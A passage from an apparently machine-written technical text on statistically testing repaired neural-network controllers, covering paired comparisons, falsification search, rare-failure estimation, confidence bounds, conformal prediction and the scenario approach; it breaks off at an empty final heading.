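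Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) ran into the limits of a fixed test suite when they repaired networks that play Super Mario Bros. in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*. To build the suite, a search program looked for a way through each level and backed up whenever the character died. The states it backed up to became the test states, since they are close to danger but still allow an escape. Each test starts the network in one of these states and lets it play for a set number of steps, with a 1% chance that a random action replaces its own. The random actions take the game slightly off the usual path to test whether the network can recover.

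On the third level, the first repair brought the failure rate on these tests close to zero, but the repaired networks still did badly at the level because they failed at a point the tests did not cover. On the fourth level, the first repair fixed most of the failing tests but caused others to fail, and made the network less safe overall. A second repair fixed most of the remaining failures.

A repaired controller may also never visit the states saved from the middle of old runs. Suppose the old cruise controller braked late, so its runs contained many states with short gaps and high closing speeds. Testing the new controller from those states shows whether it can recover from a dangerous situation. But if the new controller brakes early, it mostly operates at longer gaps and lower closing speeds, which these tests don't cover. New runs from the original initial set avoid this problem because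 each controller then produces its own later states.

### Running both controllers from the same starts

The best way to see what a repair changed is to run the old and new controllers from the same starts, with the same random disturbances. Consider 1,000 such pairs, in which the number of safe runs rises from 940 to 990:

| | Safe after repair | Unsafe after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe before repair | 932 | 8 | 940 |
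| Unsafe before repair | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The repair fixed 58 failing runs and broke 8 that had passed. The net gain of 50 doesn't show that eight of the ten remaining failures are new. If starts like those eight are ten times as common in service as starts like the 58, the repair causes more failures than it prevents, even though the safety rate improved in the test.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that runs robot controllers on tasks with and without a sudden change in the scene, reports the fraction of successes that become failures when the scene changes. The same measure for a repair is the number of previously safe runs that become unsafe divided by the number that were safe before, here $8/940$, or about 0.85%.

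McNemar's test checks whether a net improvement could be luck. It uses only the 66 runs whose outcome changed, because the other 934 do not favour either controller. If the repair were equally likely to fix a run or break one, each change would be like a coin toss, and about 33 of the 66 would be newly broken runs. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 58 to 8 is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{66}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{66} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10},$$

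so luck is not a plausible explanation. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two ways of generating robot actions, uses this exact formula when fewer than 25 outcomes change, and otherwise an approximation:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|58-8|-1)^2}{66} \approx 36.4.$$

That gives a $p$ of about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, which leads to the same conclusion. A computer can evaluate the exact sum instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

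A tiny $p$ shows only that fixes are more common than breaks. It does not make the eight regressions acceptable. A repair that fixes eight runs and breaks eight others has a $p$ of 1, although it changes the outcome of 16 runs. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design scientific instruments, reports the numbers of changed cases alongside $p$ so that readers can see how few cases a difference may rest on.

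Pairing can also make a comparison far more precise, though it barely does in the example above because the two controllers fail from almost entirely different starts. A smaller repair might fix ten of the 60 failures and break nothing. If each controller were tested from its own random starts, a rise from 940 to 950 safe runs would be about as large as its standard error, so it would be weak evidence of improvement. When both controllers use the same starts, all ten changes are improvements, and McNemar's test gives a $p$ of about 0.002.

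If the simulator draws all its random numbers from a single stream, one extra draw triggered by the new controller changes the wind from then on. Tying each random number to its source and time step keeps the disturbances the same for both controllers. On real machines, gusts of wind can't be repeated, so some runs will change outcome by chance. Running the old controller twice from each start shows how many.

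Results on real robots can also drift over time. *Mulligan* cites a robot controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of eight from identical starts, after an unrelated change in the laboratory. If someone had repaired the controller between the two sets of trials, the repair would have been blamed for the drop. The study's remedy is to alternate between the controllers within one session. Because real trials are expensive, testers are tempted to stop as soon as one controller seems to be ahead. Stopping early with an ordinary statistical test produces too many false discoveries, but the method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* allows it while controlling the error rate.

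### One repaired network or a repair method

McNemar's test compares two particular networks, so it does not show how the results would vary if the repair were repeated. Retraining involves randomness, such as the order of the training examples, and a different random seed can produce a different controller. Kresse and colleagues used STLGym, a reinforcement learning tool, to retrain cruise controllers over 200,000 additional time steps. In some runs the reward fell substantially, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run. In the Super Mario experiments of Tappler and colleagues, one test on the fourth level still failed in three of five repetitions of the repair, so an engineer who did the repair only once could easily have seen that test either pass or fail.

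More test runs do not make up for too few training seeds. Suppose true safety rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With five seeds, the average has a standard error of at least $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.3$ points, even with a million runs per controller. *LIBERO-MAX* notes that its uncertainty intervals leave out differences in training, as does any interval computed from the test runs of a single network.

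Comparing failures across seeds is also useful. *NeutronGym* reports how often two networks trained with different seeds have the same outcome on the same case. If repaired controllers trained with different seeds fail from the same starts, that would suggest a gap in the training data or a flaw in the method. If they fail from different starts, the cause is more likely to be random variation in training, and adding examples from one controller's failures may not help another.

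### Searching for a failure

Most random test runs cover situations that a decent controller handles easily. Falsification instead searches for a run that violates the safety requirement, usually by minimizing the robustness score. In a common version, simulated annealing, the program picks a random input, runs the system and computes the score. It then changes the input slightly and repeats the run. It always keeps a change that lowers the score, and sometimes keeps one that raises it to avoid getting stuck at a local minimum. The search ends when the score turns negative.

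If the tester has the system's equations, the search can be more direct. Clavière and colleagues find the point at which a safe run comes closest to the edge of the safe region, then calculate how to move the start so that this point shifts towards the edge. The calculation uses the matrix $K_j$, which describes how a small change in the start affects the state at step $j$. It begins as the identity matrix and grows by the chain rule:

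$$K_{j+1} = \frac{\partial x_{j+1}}{\partial x_j}\,K_j.$$

One experiment compared 250 steps of this gradient search with 250 uniform random starts on networks from various stages of training. On each of the ten quadrotor networks, random starts found no failures and the gradient search found between 7 and 47. On 13 car networks, a grid found failures in six, random starts in five and the gradient search in 12. The one car network it missed failed from two of the random starts and one grid point, so combining methods is safer than using only the best one.

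*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two falsification tools on eight neural controllers. PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, was run with simulated annealing on the system itself. Synthify, the team's own tool, first builds a simple program that imitates the neural network and runs much faster, then searches for inputs that make this program fail. If such an input is harmless for the real network, Synthify uses it to improve the imitation. When a safety requirement has several parts, Synthify also varies which part it tries to violate, so that it does not keep finding the easiest violation.

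Each tool made 50 search attempts per controller. In a separate test, each tool had ten minutes to find as many violations as it could. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

| System | Successful attempts, PSY-TaLiRo | Successful attempts, Synthify | Violations in ten minutes, PSY-TaLiRo | Violations in ten minutes, Synthify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8 | 561.1 |
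| Pendulum | 0% | 100% | 0 | 23.9 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 100% | 82.4 | 177.1 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 100% | 59.9 | 150.9 |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 100% | 0 | 159.3 |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 100% | 5.7 | 626.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 100% | 0 | 472.0 |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 100% | 90.1 | 470.7 |

On average, 54.5% of PSY-TaLiRo's attempts succeeded, compared with 100% of Synthify's. Synthify also found violations of 83.9% of the separate parts of the safety requirements, compared with 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo. Most of Synthify's higher success rate seems to come from the imitation program, since only 51.7% of its attempts succeeded without that program. When Synthify didn't vary the target, its success rate stayed the same, but the share of violated parts fell to 46.0%. Shi and colleagues left out seven other controllers that had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments,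 so the comparison covers only controllers already known to fail.

These percentages measure how often a search finds a violation, not how often the controller fails. Each attempt is a whole search, which may involve many runs. The pendulum controller's figures of 0% and 100% differ only because they come from different search tools. Dividing the number of violations by the number of runs in a search would also be a poor measure of how often the controller fails in use, because the search chooses each run based on which earlier runs came close to failing.

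The zeros also show why a search that finds no violations does not prove a controller safe. For each of three controllers, PSY-TaLiRo made 500 attempts across the ten repetitions without finding a violation, while Synthify found one every time. An engineer who planned to repair the eight-car platoon controller until PSY-TaLiRo found no violations would have changed nothing. Such a search is better evidence if the same tool, with the same settings, found failures before the repair. Even then, the repair may have moved the failures to cases the tool does not test.

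Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It treats the disturbances as the moves of an opponent, often itself trained by reinforcement learning, that earns a reward for causing a crash and pays a penalty for every unlikely disturbance. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat this as a separate task from finding any failure and from estimating the probability of failure. If sensor errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

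$$\log p(X) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^2,$$

and the most likely crash is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. A crash that takes ten errors of one standard deviation is about 1,800 times as likely as a crash that takes a single error of five, if all the other errors are zero in both cases. This helps an engineer decide what to repair first. It does not give the total probability of failure, because a thousand different unlikely sequences may together matter more than the single most likely one.

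### Searching around the repaired region

After a local repair, a run of the old controller that never enters the changed region will be identical under the new controller, provided the system is deterministic or both runs use the same disturbances. Fixes and regressions can therefore occur only from starts whose old runs enter the region. If 5% of starts lead into the region, 1,000 ordinary pairs of runs will contain only about 50 that could differ. The tester can instead run the old controller from many starts, keep those whose runs enter the region, and compare the two controllers on 1,000 of them. Multiplying the resulting regression rate by 5% gives the overall rate. This method doesn't work after retraining the whole network, because any run may change.

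When hardly any runs enter the region, the tester has to search for starts that lead there. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) describes a way to produce runs that pass close to a chosen state at a chosen time. A separate network is trained on pairs of neighbouring runs to predict how the start must change to shift a later state by a given small amount. The search uses these predictions to move the start in small steps, and occasionally simulates a run to correct its course. It needs only recorded runs and a simulator, so it also works in the black-box setting. A tester could use it to target states just inside and outside the border of a patch. However, the underlying theory assumes that the closed loop responds smoothly to small changes, and this assumption fails at the border if the patch makes the action jump there.

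### Estimating very small failure rates

Suppose a repaired controller fails in 1 of 100,000 runs. With $N$ ordinary random runs and a failure probability of $P$, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}.$$

To bring this down to 10%, a tester needs about 10 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At one second of computing per run, that takes 116 days on a single processor. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that direct estimation is often impractical for this reason.

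Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a harsher distribution $q$ instead of the realistic distribution $p$, and gives each failing run a weight:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ is unsafe}]\,\frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}.$$

If a failing run was 1,000 times as likely under the test distribution $q$ as in reality, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting is essential because, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023) point out in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, probabilities may be misleading if a tester speeds up the process that produces failures. Leaving out the weights would be the clearest example.

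Suppose a drone hits a wall on its right if a single gust exceeds 4.265 standard deviations, which happens once in 100,000 flights. If the tester draws gusts from a distribution centred on 4.265 instead of zero, about half of the simulated flights crash. With the weights, the tester needs about 480 runs instead of 10 million to estimate the crash rate with a relative error of 10%.

If there is a second wall at the same distance on the left, the true failure probability doubles to 2 in 100,000, but the tester's gusts almost never blow hard enough to the left. The estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 and the calculated error stays at 10%, so the tester can't detect the mistake from the results. A repair can create this situation by removing the kind of failure that $q$ was designed for and introducing another, so a tester should search for new failures before reusing the old $q$.

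Long runs cause a different problem, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor for every time step, and shifts unrelated to the failure add noise to it. Suppose a crash depends on the wind in only 10 of 100 steps, but the tester shifts the wind by half a standard deviation in all of them. The 90 unnecessary shifts multiply the number of runs needed by roughly $e^{22.5}$, or 6 billion. Delecki and colleagues write that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long horizons and large state spaces, and propose one that adapts the disturbances to the current state of the system.

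Multilevel splitting keeps the realistic disturbances and breaks a rare failure into several less rare steps. For the two cars, the levels could be gaps of 20, 12, 7, 3 and 0 metres. The tester makes 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that gets below 20 metres, at the moment it does so. The next 1,000 runs start from these saved states with new random disturbances, and the tester records how many get below 12 metres, and so on. The probability of a crash is the product of the five fractions:

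$$\hat{P} = \hat{P}_1\hat{P}_2\hat{P}_3\hat{P}_4\hat{P}_5.$$

In the ideal case, each fraction is about 0.1, the stages are independent, and the product is 1 in 100,000. The relative error is then approximately

$$\sqrt{5 \cdot \frac{1-0.1}{1000 \cdot 0.1}} \approx 21\%$$

from 5,000 runs in total. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision, and with 5,000 runs it would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one failure.

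Real systems fall short of this ideal. All the runs in a late stage may descend from two or three early ones, and 1,000 such runs contain much less information than the formula assumes. The levels can also be badly chosen. A gap of 30 metres at a closing speed of 25 m/s is more dangerous than a gap of 10 metres at 1 m/s, yet a tester who based the levels on the gap alone would save the second state and drop the first. The tester could choose better levels using the losing set, if it were known. If crashes mostly happen because another car suddenly cuts in, few of the saved states will be relevant to those crashes. And if the system is deterministic after the start, every copy of a saved state will repeat the same run, so the tester has to vary the start states instead.

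Two checks catch some of these problems. The tester can repeat the whole procedure several times with new random numbers and see whether the estimates differ by more than the formula predicts. The tester can also try the method first on an easier version of the problem, such as the unrepaired controller, whose failures may be common enough to count with ordinary random runs. Neither check will reveal a type of failure that none of the runs reached.

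## What a count of safe runs can prove

A type of failure that no test run has reached may still exist, but it cannot be very common, because otherwise some run would probably have reached it. A tester can therefore turn a count of safe runs into an upper limit on the failure rate. The argument assumes that each run draws its start and disturbances independently from the distribution $D$, and that each fails with the same unknown probability $p$.

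### When no run fails

The chance that all $n$ runs are safe is $(1-p)^n$. For large $p$ this chance is tiny, so a clean test counts against large values of $p$. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every $p$ for which a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could still be as high as 5.8% after 50 clean runs and 0.30% after 1,000. One of the docking controllers that Kresse and colleagues tested was safe in all 1,000 runs, but it could still fail 3,000 times in a million dockings. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean runs.

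The 95% confidence level means that if many testers apply the formula to controllers of every kind, at most 5% of them will report a limit below the true failure rate. It isn't the probability that this particular controller's failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires first specifying how plausible each failure rate was before the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

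### When some runs fail

The same reasoning works with $k$ failures. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had exactly a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which a computer solves in an instant. (Statistical software often prints a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% on each side. For 1,000 clean runs its upper end is 0.37%.)

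Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which has a simple formula:

$$p \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Clopper–Pearson limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.87% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 3.97% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 4.37% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 4.87% |

Hoeffding's margin is 3.87 points in every row because it is calculated for the widest possible spread of outcomes, which for pass-or-fail runs occurs at a failure rate of 50%. The margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so bounding the failure rate below one in a million this way would take about 1.5 trillion runs without a failure.

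Hoeffding's inequality has the advantage of working for any score between 0 and 1, including the share of time a run spends outside the unsafe set. Yu and colleagues measured a time safety rate of 99.13% for their repaired drone over 50 runs. Hoeffding's margin for 50 runs is 17.3 points, so at 95% confidence the true rate is at least 81.8%. That is probably far too pessimistic. Methods that use the measured spread between runs could give a tighter bound, but the average was published without the spread.

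The exact bound also applies to regressions. In the earlier example of paired runs, a repair broke 8 of 940 safe runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the regression rate.

### One run is one test

The roughly 60,000 observations in the 50 drone runs should not be counted as separate tests, because the drone's position at one observation almost fixes its position a tenth of a second later. If nothing random happens after the start, the start determines all 1,200 observations in a run, so the sample contains only 50 independent draws. Counting every observation as a separate test would wrongly cut Hoeffding's margin from 17.3 percentage points to 0.5.

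Suppose 2% of starts lead to a collision that lasts ten seconds, so one observation in 600 is unsafe. If observations were independent, the chance that all 60,000 are safe would be about $10^{-44}$. But observations from the same run are not independent. All 50 starts must avoid the bad 2%, and the chance of that is $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$.

Whole runs can depend on each other too. A tester who makes 1,000 runs by replaying 20 recorded traffic scenes 50 times each may have done little more than 20 tests, if the scene mostly decides the outcome. Twenty tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of 13.9%. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem for a nuclear plant's safety software in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic,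 since dependent tests can easily all pass even when the software fails too often. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they describe cases in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because a long streak of successes may be a sign that successes come in clusters.

### Repairing until the test passes

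Many repair procedures alternate between testing and repair until a test finds no failure. Suppose the test is 50 runs and the controller fails in 2% of them. It passes with a probability of 36%. If it fails the test, the engineer retrains it and tests again with new runs. Suppose the retraining achieves nothing. The chance that the controller passes at least one of five tests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.364)^5 \approx 90\%.$$

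The engineer then has a test with no failures and can plausibly credit five rounds of repair, although the controller still fails as often as it did before them.

A controller with a 2% failure rate has practically no chance of passing a 1,000-run test, but the problem remains at lower failure rates. A controller that fails in 0.1% of runs passes such a test 37% of the time, and again has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. Repeated testing also lowers the confidence level. A controller whose failure rate is exactly at the 95% limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, so the limit that the engineer reports at 95% confidence actually has a confidence level of about 77%.

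One remedy is to freeze the controller and test it once on fresh runs. If failures occur, the result to report is the Clopper–Pearson limit for that number of failures. Repairing the controller again and scheduling another test would restart the cycle of repair and testing that this remedy is meant to end.

If more rounds are likely, the engineer can split the 5% error budget between them in advance. With five rounds, each test gets 1%, and the limit for 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.30% to 0.46%. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the engineer can give round $j$ a share of $0.05/(j(j+1))$. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many rounds there are. By round ten, the limit for 1,000 clean runs has risen to only 0.77%.

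Testers also like to watch results as they arrive and stop when they look good. The formulas above don't allow this because they assume a fixed $n$, but a sequential test does. To show that a controller fails in less than 1% of runs, the tester starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by $0.998/0.99 \approx 1.008$ after every safe run and by 0.2 after every failure. (Each factor is the probability of that outcome for a controller that fails in 0.2% of runs, divided by its probability for one that fails in 1%.) For any controller with a failure rate of 1% or more, the expected score never rises from one run to the next, so the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

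This takes 373 safe runs, compared with 299 for a fixed test of the same claim. Each failure adds about 200 safe runs to the requirement. After a repair, the score must be reset to 1, because safe runs of the old controller are not evidence about the new one. The threshold must also rise to account for the extra round.

### How much testing a program needs after a fix

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this question long before it came up for neural controllers. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensors report a dangerous situation. The design allowed the software to fail in at most one in 1,000 of these situations, called demands. By the clean-run formula, 4,603 simulated demands without a failure show with 99% confidence that the software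 meets this limit.

If the software failed during the test, the regulator would insist on a fix. One proposal was to treat the fixed program as new and give it the same test again, with no credit for its earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient because it also ignores the failure. An early failure suggests that the program, or the team that wrote it, is not very good.

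They use Bayesian statistics, which does assign probabilities to the failure rate itself. Before the test, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. After $r$ failures in $n$ demands, the relative plausibility of each value is proportional to

$$p^r(1-p)^{n-r}.$$

The requirement is now a 99% probability that $p$ is below one in 1,000. Without a failure, this takes 4,602 demands, almost the same as before. With one failure, it takes 6,635 in total, regardless of when the failure occurred. If the program fails on demand 1,000, it must handle another 5,635 without error. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the test, it must handle another 2,033.

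Littlewood and Wright also find this rule unsatisfactory, because a 99% probability that $p$ is small leaves a 1% probability that it is larger, and the rule doesn't limit how much larger it could be. They prefer to require a high probability that the program will handle a given number of future demands without failure. For 46 future demands and a probability of about 99%, a test with no failures again takes 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the program fails on the last of the original 4,602 demands, another 4,627 are needed, which is more than the original test required.

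Assuming that all failure rates are equally likely at the start is convenient but hard to defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) keeps only part of this assumption. It fixes the prior probabilities of three ranges of $p$ and assumes the worst distribution within each. The table gives the total number of demands under each rule, with the ranges divided at one in a million and one in 10,000.

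| Failures so far | 99% sure that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000 | 99% sure of the next 46 demands | Same, with worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

So the choice of prior matters more here than the first failure does. With only two ranges, no number of successes would be enough after a single failure.

All these rules assume that the fix leaves the failure rate unchanged. For ordinary software, this is a cautious assumption if the fix works, since removing a fault should lower the rate. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad fix could make the program much worse and that their model leaves this out. This is a serious gap for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change every action and regressions are common. The old network's 4,601 successes seem a poor reason to shorten the new network's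 test to 2,033 runs. A cautious engineer could let earlier failures lengthen the next test but never let earlier successes shorten it. A failure on demand 1,000 would then require 5,635 further demands, and a failure on the last demand would require another 4,602.

Runs recorded before a repair are more useful as evidence when the repair is a local patch, because runs that never entered the patched region stay the same. But the engineer usually draws the region around the failures in those runs, so the absence of failures outside it partly reflects how the region was chosen. The old runs count fully only if they were not used to choose the region. Runs that enter the region need new tests either way.

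### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies this kind of counting to a formally written requirement, such as "stay 5 metres behind the front car and reach the exit within 60 seconds". A program samples whole runs, checks each one against the requirement and stops when it can accept or reject a claim about $p$ at the chosen confidence.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this check into a training loop for two simulated machines, a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor. The network first trains on a small set of scenarios, each a start state with a sequence of disturbances. Once the network is safe in all of them, the checker tests it on new ones. A scenario counts as a failure if the network breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward. Any failures join the training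 set, training resumes, and the next check starts from scratch. The target is a failure probability of at most 1% at 99% confidence, which requires 459 runs without a failure by the formula above.

Curcio and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the final network. Starting each check from scratch keeps the results of different networks separate but doesn't limit the number of attempts. If each check has at most a 1% chance of passing a network that falls just short of the required safety rate, ten checks of such networks have up to a 9.6% chance of passing at least one. Their method also enlarges the region of start states in steps and runs at least one check per step, so the number of attempts can grow quickly.

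The final regions were larger than those a conventional controller could cover with a mathematical guarantee, by a factor of 6.14 for the cart and 224 for the quadrotor. If these factors compare volumes, both correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

In high dimensions, the 1% limit can also miss failures concentrated in a small region. The original quadrotor region is only 1/224 (0.45%) of the enlarged one, so a network could fail from every start in the original region and still meet the limit overall. Curcio and colleagues tested the original region separately and found no failures. A separate test like this is needed whenever a test region is enlarged, because finding no failures in a large region is weak evidence about a small part of it.

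### Conformal prediction

A count of failures ignores how close the safe runs came to failing. Conformal prediction uses that information. Each run gets a score that is higher for worse runs, for example the smallest gap between two cars with a minus sign. The tester makes $K$ runs, called the calibration set, and sorts their scores. The method then takes as its threshold $C$ the score with rank

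$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

counted from the best, where $\delta$ is the acceptable failure probability. With 99 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, this is the 95th score, or the fifth worst. If the gap in that run was 1.2 metres, the claim is that a new run will keep at least 1.2 metres with a probability of 95%.

If the new run comes from the same distribution as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the best 95. This argument makes no assumption about the controller or the shape of the distribution, but it requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ runs, which is 999 for $\delta = 0.1\%$.

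Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, stress that this 95% is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. It describes what happens if someone repeats the whole procedure many times, with 99 new calibration runs each time. An engineer who calibrates once and then uses the controller for years has one fixed threshold, which may be a lucky or an unlucky one. If the scores vary continuously, the share of future runs that a fixed threshold covers follows a beta distribution:

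$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(K+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (K+1)\delta \rfloor.$$

For 99 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, average coverage is 95%, but 44% of calibration sets give a threshold that covers less than 95%, and 2.5% give one that covers less than 90%.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, trained a network to steer a simulated car around obstacles to a target. They scored each run by how far it strayed outside a series of safe boxes, so a score of zero meant the car arrived safely. For each of three routes, all 1,000 test runs scored zero. The threshold for $\delta = 0.1\%$ was therefore also zero, and they concluded that any new run will meet the requirement with 99.9% confidence.

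The theorem that Xu and colleagues cite gives a guarantee only on average over possible sets of runs. Consider a controller that fails in 1% of runs. Almost every set of 1,000 runs will include several failures, so the threshold will be above zero, and a new run will nearly always score below it. But with a threshold above zero, a run can score below it and still be unsafe. In the rare case of 1,000 clean runs, the threshold is zero and the next run still has a 1% chance of failing. At 95% confidence, 1,000 clean runs support a failure probability of at most 0.30%. For a limit of 0.1%, the confidence is only 63%, and raising it to 95% would take 2,995 clean runs. This doesn't suggest that the controller of Xu and colleagues is unsafe, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the limit it supports at 95% confidence is about three times as high as 0.1%.

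There are versions of the method for a fixed calibration set. They promise that, with probability $1-\beta$ over the choice of calibration runs, the threshold covers at least a share $1-\delta$ of future runs. The simplest one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, raises the level at which the tester reads off the threshold from $1-\delta$ to

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2K}}.$$

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this version because its controller keeps one calibration set throughout its operation. The formula needs many runs when $\delta$ is small. For $\delta = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, it needs about 1.5 million runs before it gives any threshold. A refinement, also from Lindemann and colleagues, needs about 17,000, and a calculation with the exact beta distribution needs 2,995, the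 same as the clean-run formula.

A subtler mistake is to choose $\delta$ after seeing the results. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that the theorem requires a $\delta$ fixed in advance, and they say that a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal wrongly derived it from the number of violations in the sample. A valid correction splits the error budget over every number of violations that could have occurred. In their experiment with a chaotic oscillator, the corrected conformal limit for 1,500 samples was 2.80%, while simply counting violations on a fresh test set and applying the exact bound gave 2.26%. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.84% and 0.73%. (They allowed an error of only one in a billion, so both limits are higher than they would be at 95% confidence.)

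Dietrich and colleagues recommend counting safe runs on a fresh test set in most cases. This seems right for a repaired controller with a requirement that each run either meets or breaks. Conformal prediction is worth the trouble when the tester wants a margin, such as the 1.2 metres above. Even then, the margin covers most runs and gives no bound for the others. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a set that contains a future run with high probability can still be far from containing every state the system can reach. The uncovered 0.1% of runs may end a few centimetres outside the set or far away from it.

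### The scenario approach

So far the tester has had a finished controller. The scenario approach instead gives a guarantee for a design chosen using the sampled runs themselves. The engineer samples $N$ scenarios and chooses the best design that works in all of them, for example the shortest following distance that would have prevented every crash. How often this design will fail in a new scenario depends on the number of scenarios and on the complexity of the design, as *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains.

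For problems in which the requirements are convex (roughly, any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable) and the engineer adjusts $d$ numbers, the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson formula with $d-1$ in place of the number of failures. With one adjustable number, such as a following distance, a design fitted to 1,000 scenarios has a limit of 0.30%, the same as for 1,000 runs with no failures. With ten adjustable numbers, the limit rises to about 1.6%, the same as for nine failures. The limit grows with $d$ because a more flexible design can fit the peculiarities of the sample.

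Safety on every training run is weak evidence that a neural network is safe. The network may have more adjustable weights than there are scenarios, and then the formula gives no useful limit. The formula also assumes convex requirements, which a network's are not. The engineer therefore needs to test the network on fresh runs. The approach is more useful for choosing the few settings outside the network, such as the distance at which a backup controller takes over.

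The engineer may also discard some of the worst scenarios to get a better design, but this raises the limit. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) shows that ranking scores and discarding the worst is a scenario problem with one adjustable number. The paper derives both conformal guarantees from that problem, the average one and the one for a fixed calibration set. The methods therefore differ more in what the engineer can adjust than in what they can prove.

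### When future runs differ from the sample

Every limit in this section applies to new runs from the same distribution as the test runs. The cruise controller in the earlier example of sampling by region fails in 0.58% of runs when 9% of runs start at medium gaps and 1% start near the losing set. If denser traffic raises these shares to 15% and 5%, the same controller fails in 2.3% of runs.

Test results can still limit the failure probability in new conditions if the tester can limit how much the conditions change. If no kind of run becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, the failure probability can rise at most fivefold, so 1,000 safe runs would support a limit of 1.5%. This doesn't work for situations that the test left out, because their probability has risen from zero and no finite factor can limit the increase.

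Without the system's equations, proving more than this requires other knowledge about the system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) sorts guarantees from data into three types. Some are statistical, like those above. Others rely on a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states, and the rest rely on known structure, such as the fact that a larger gap never leads to a worse outcome. If the assumed limit or structure is correct, a finite sample can support a claim about every starting state.

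### Whether a probability is good enough

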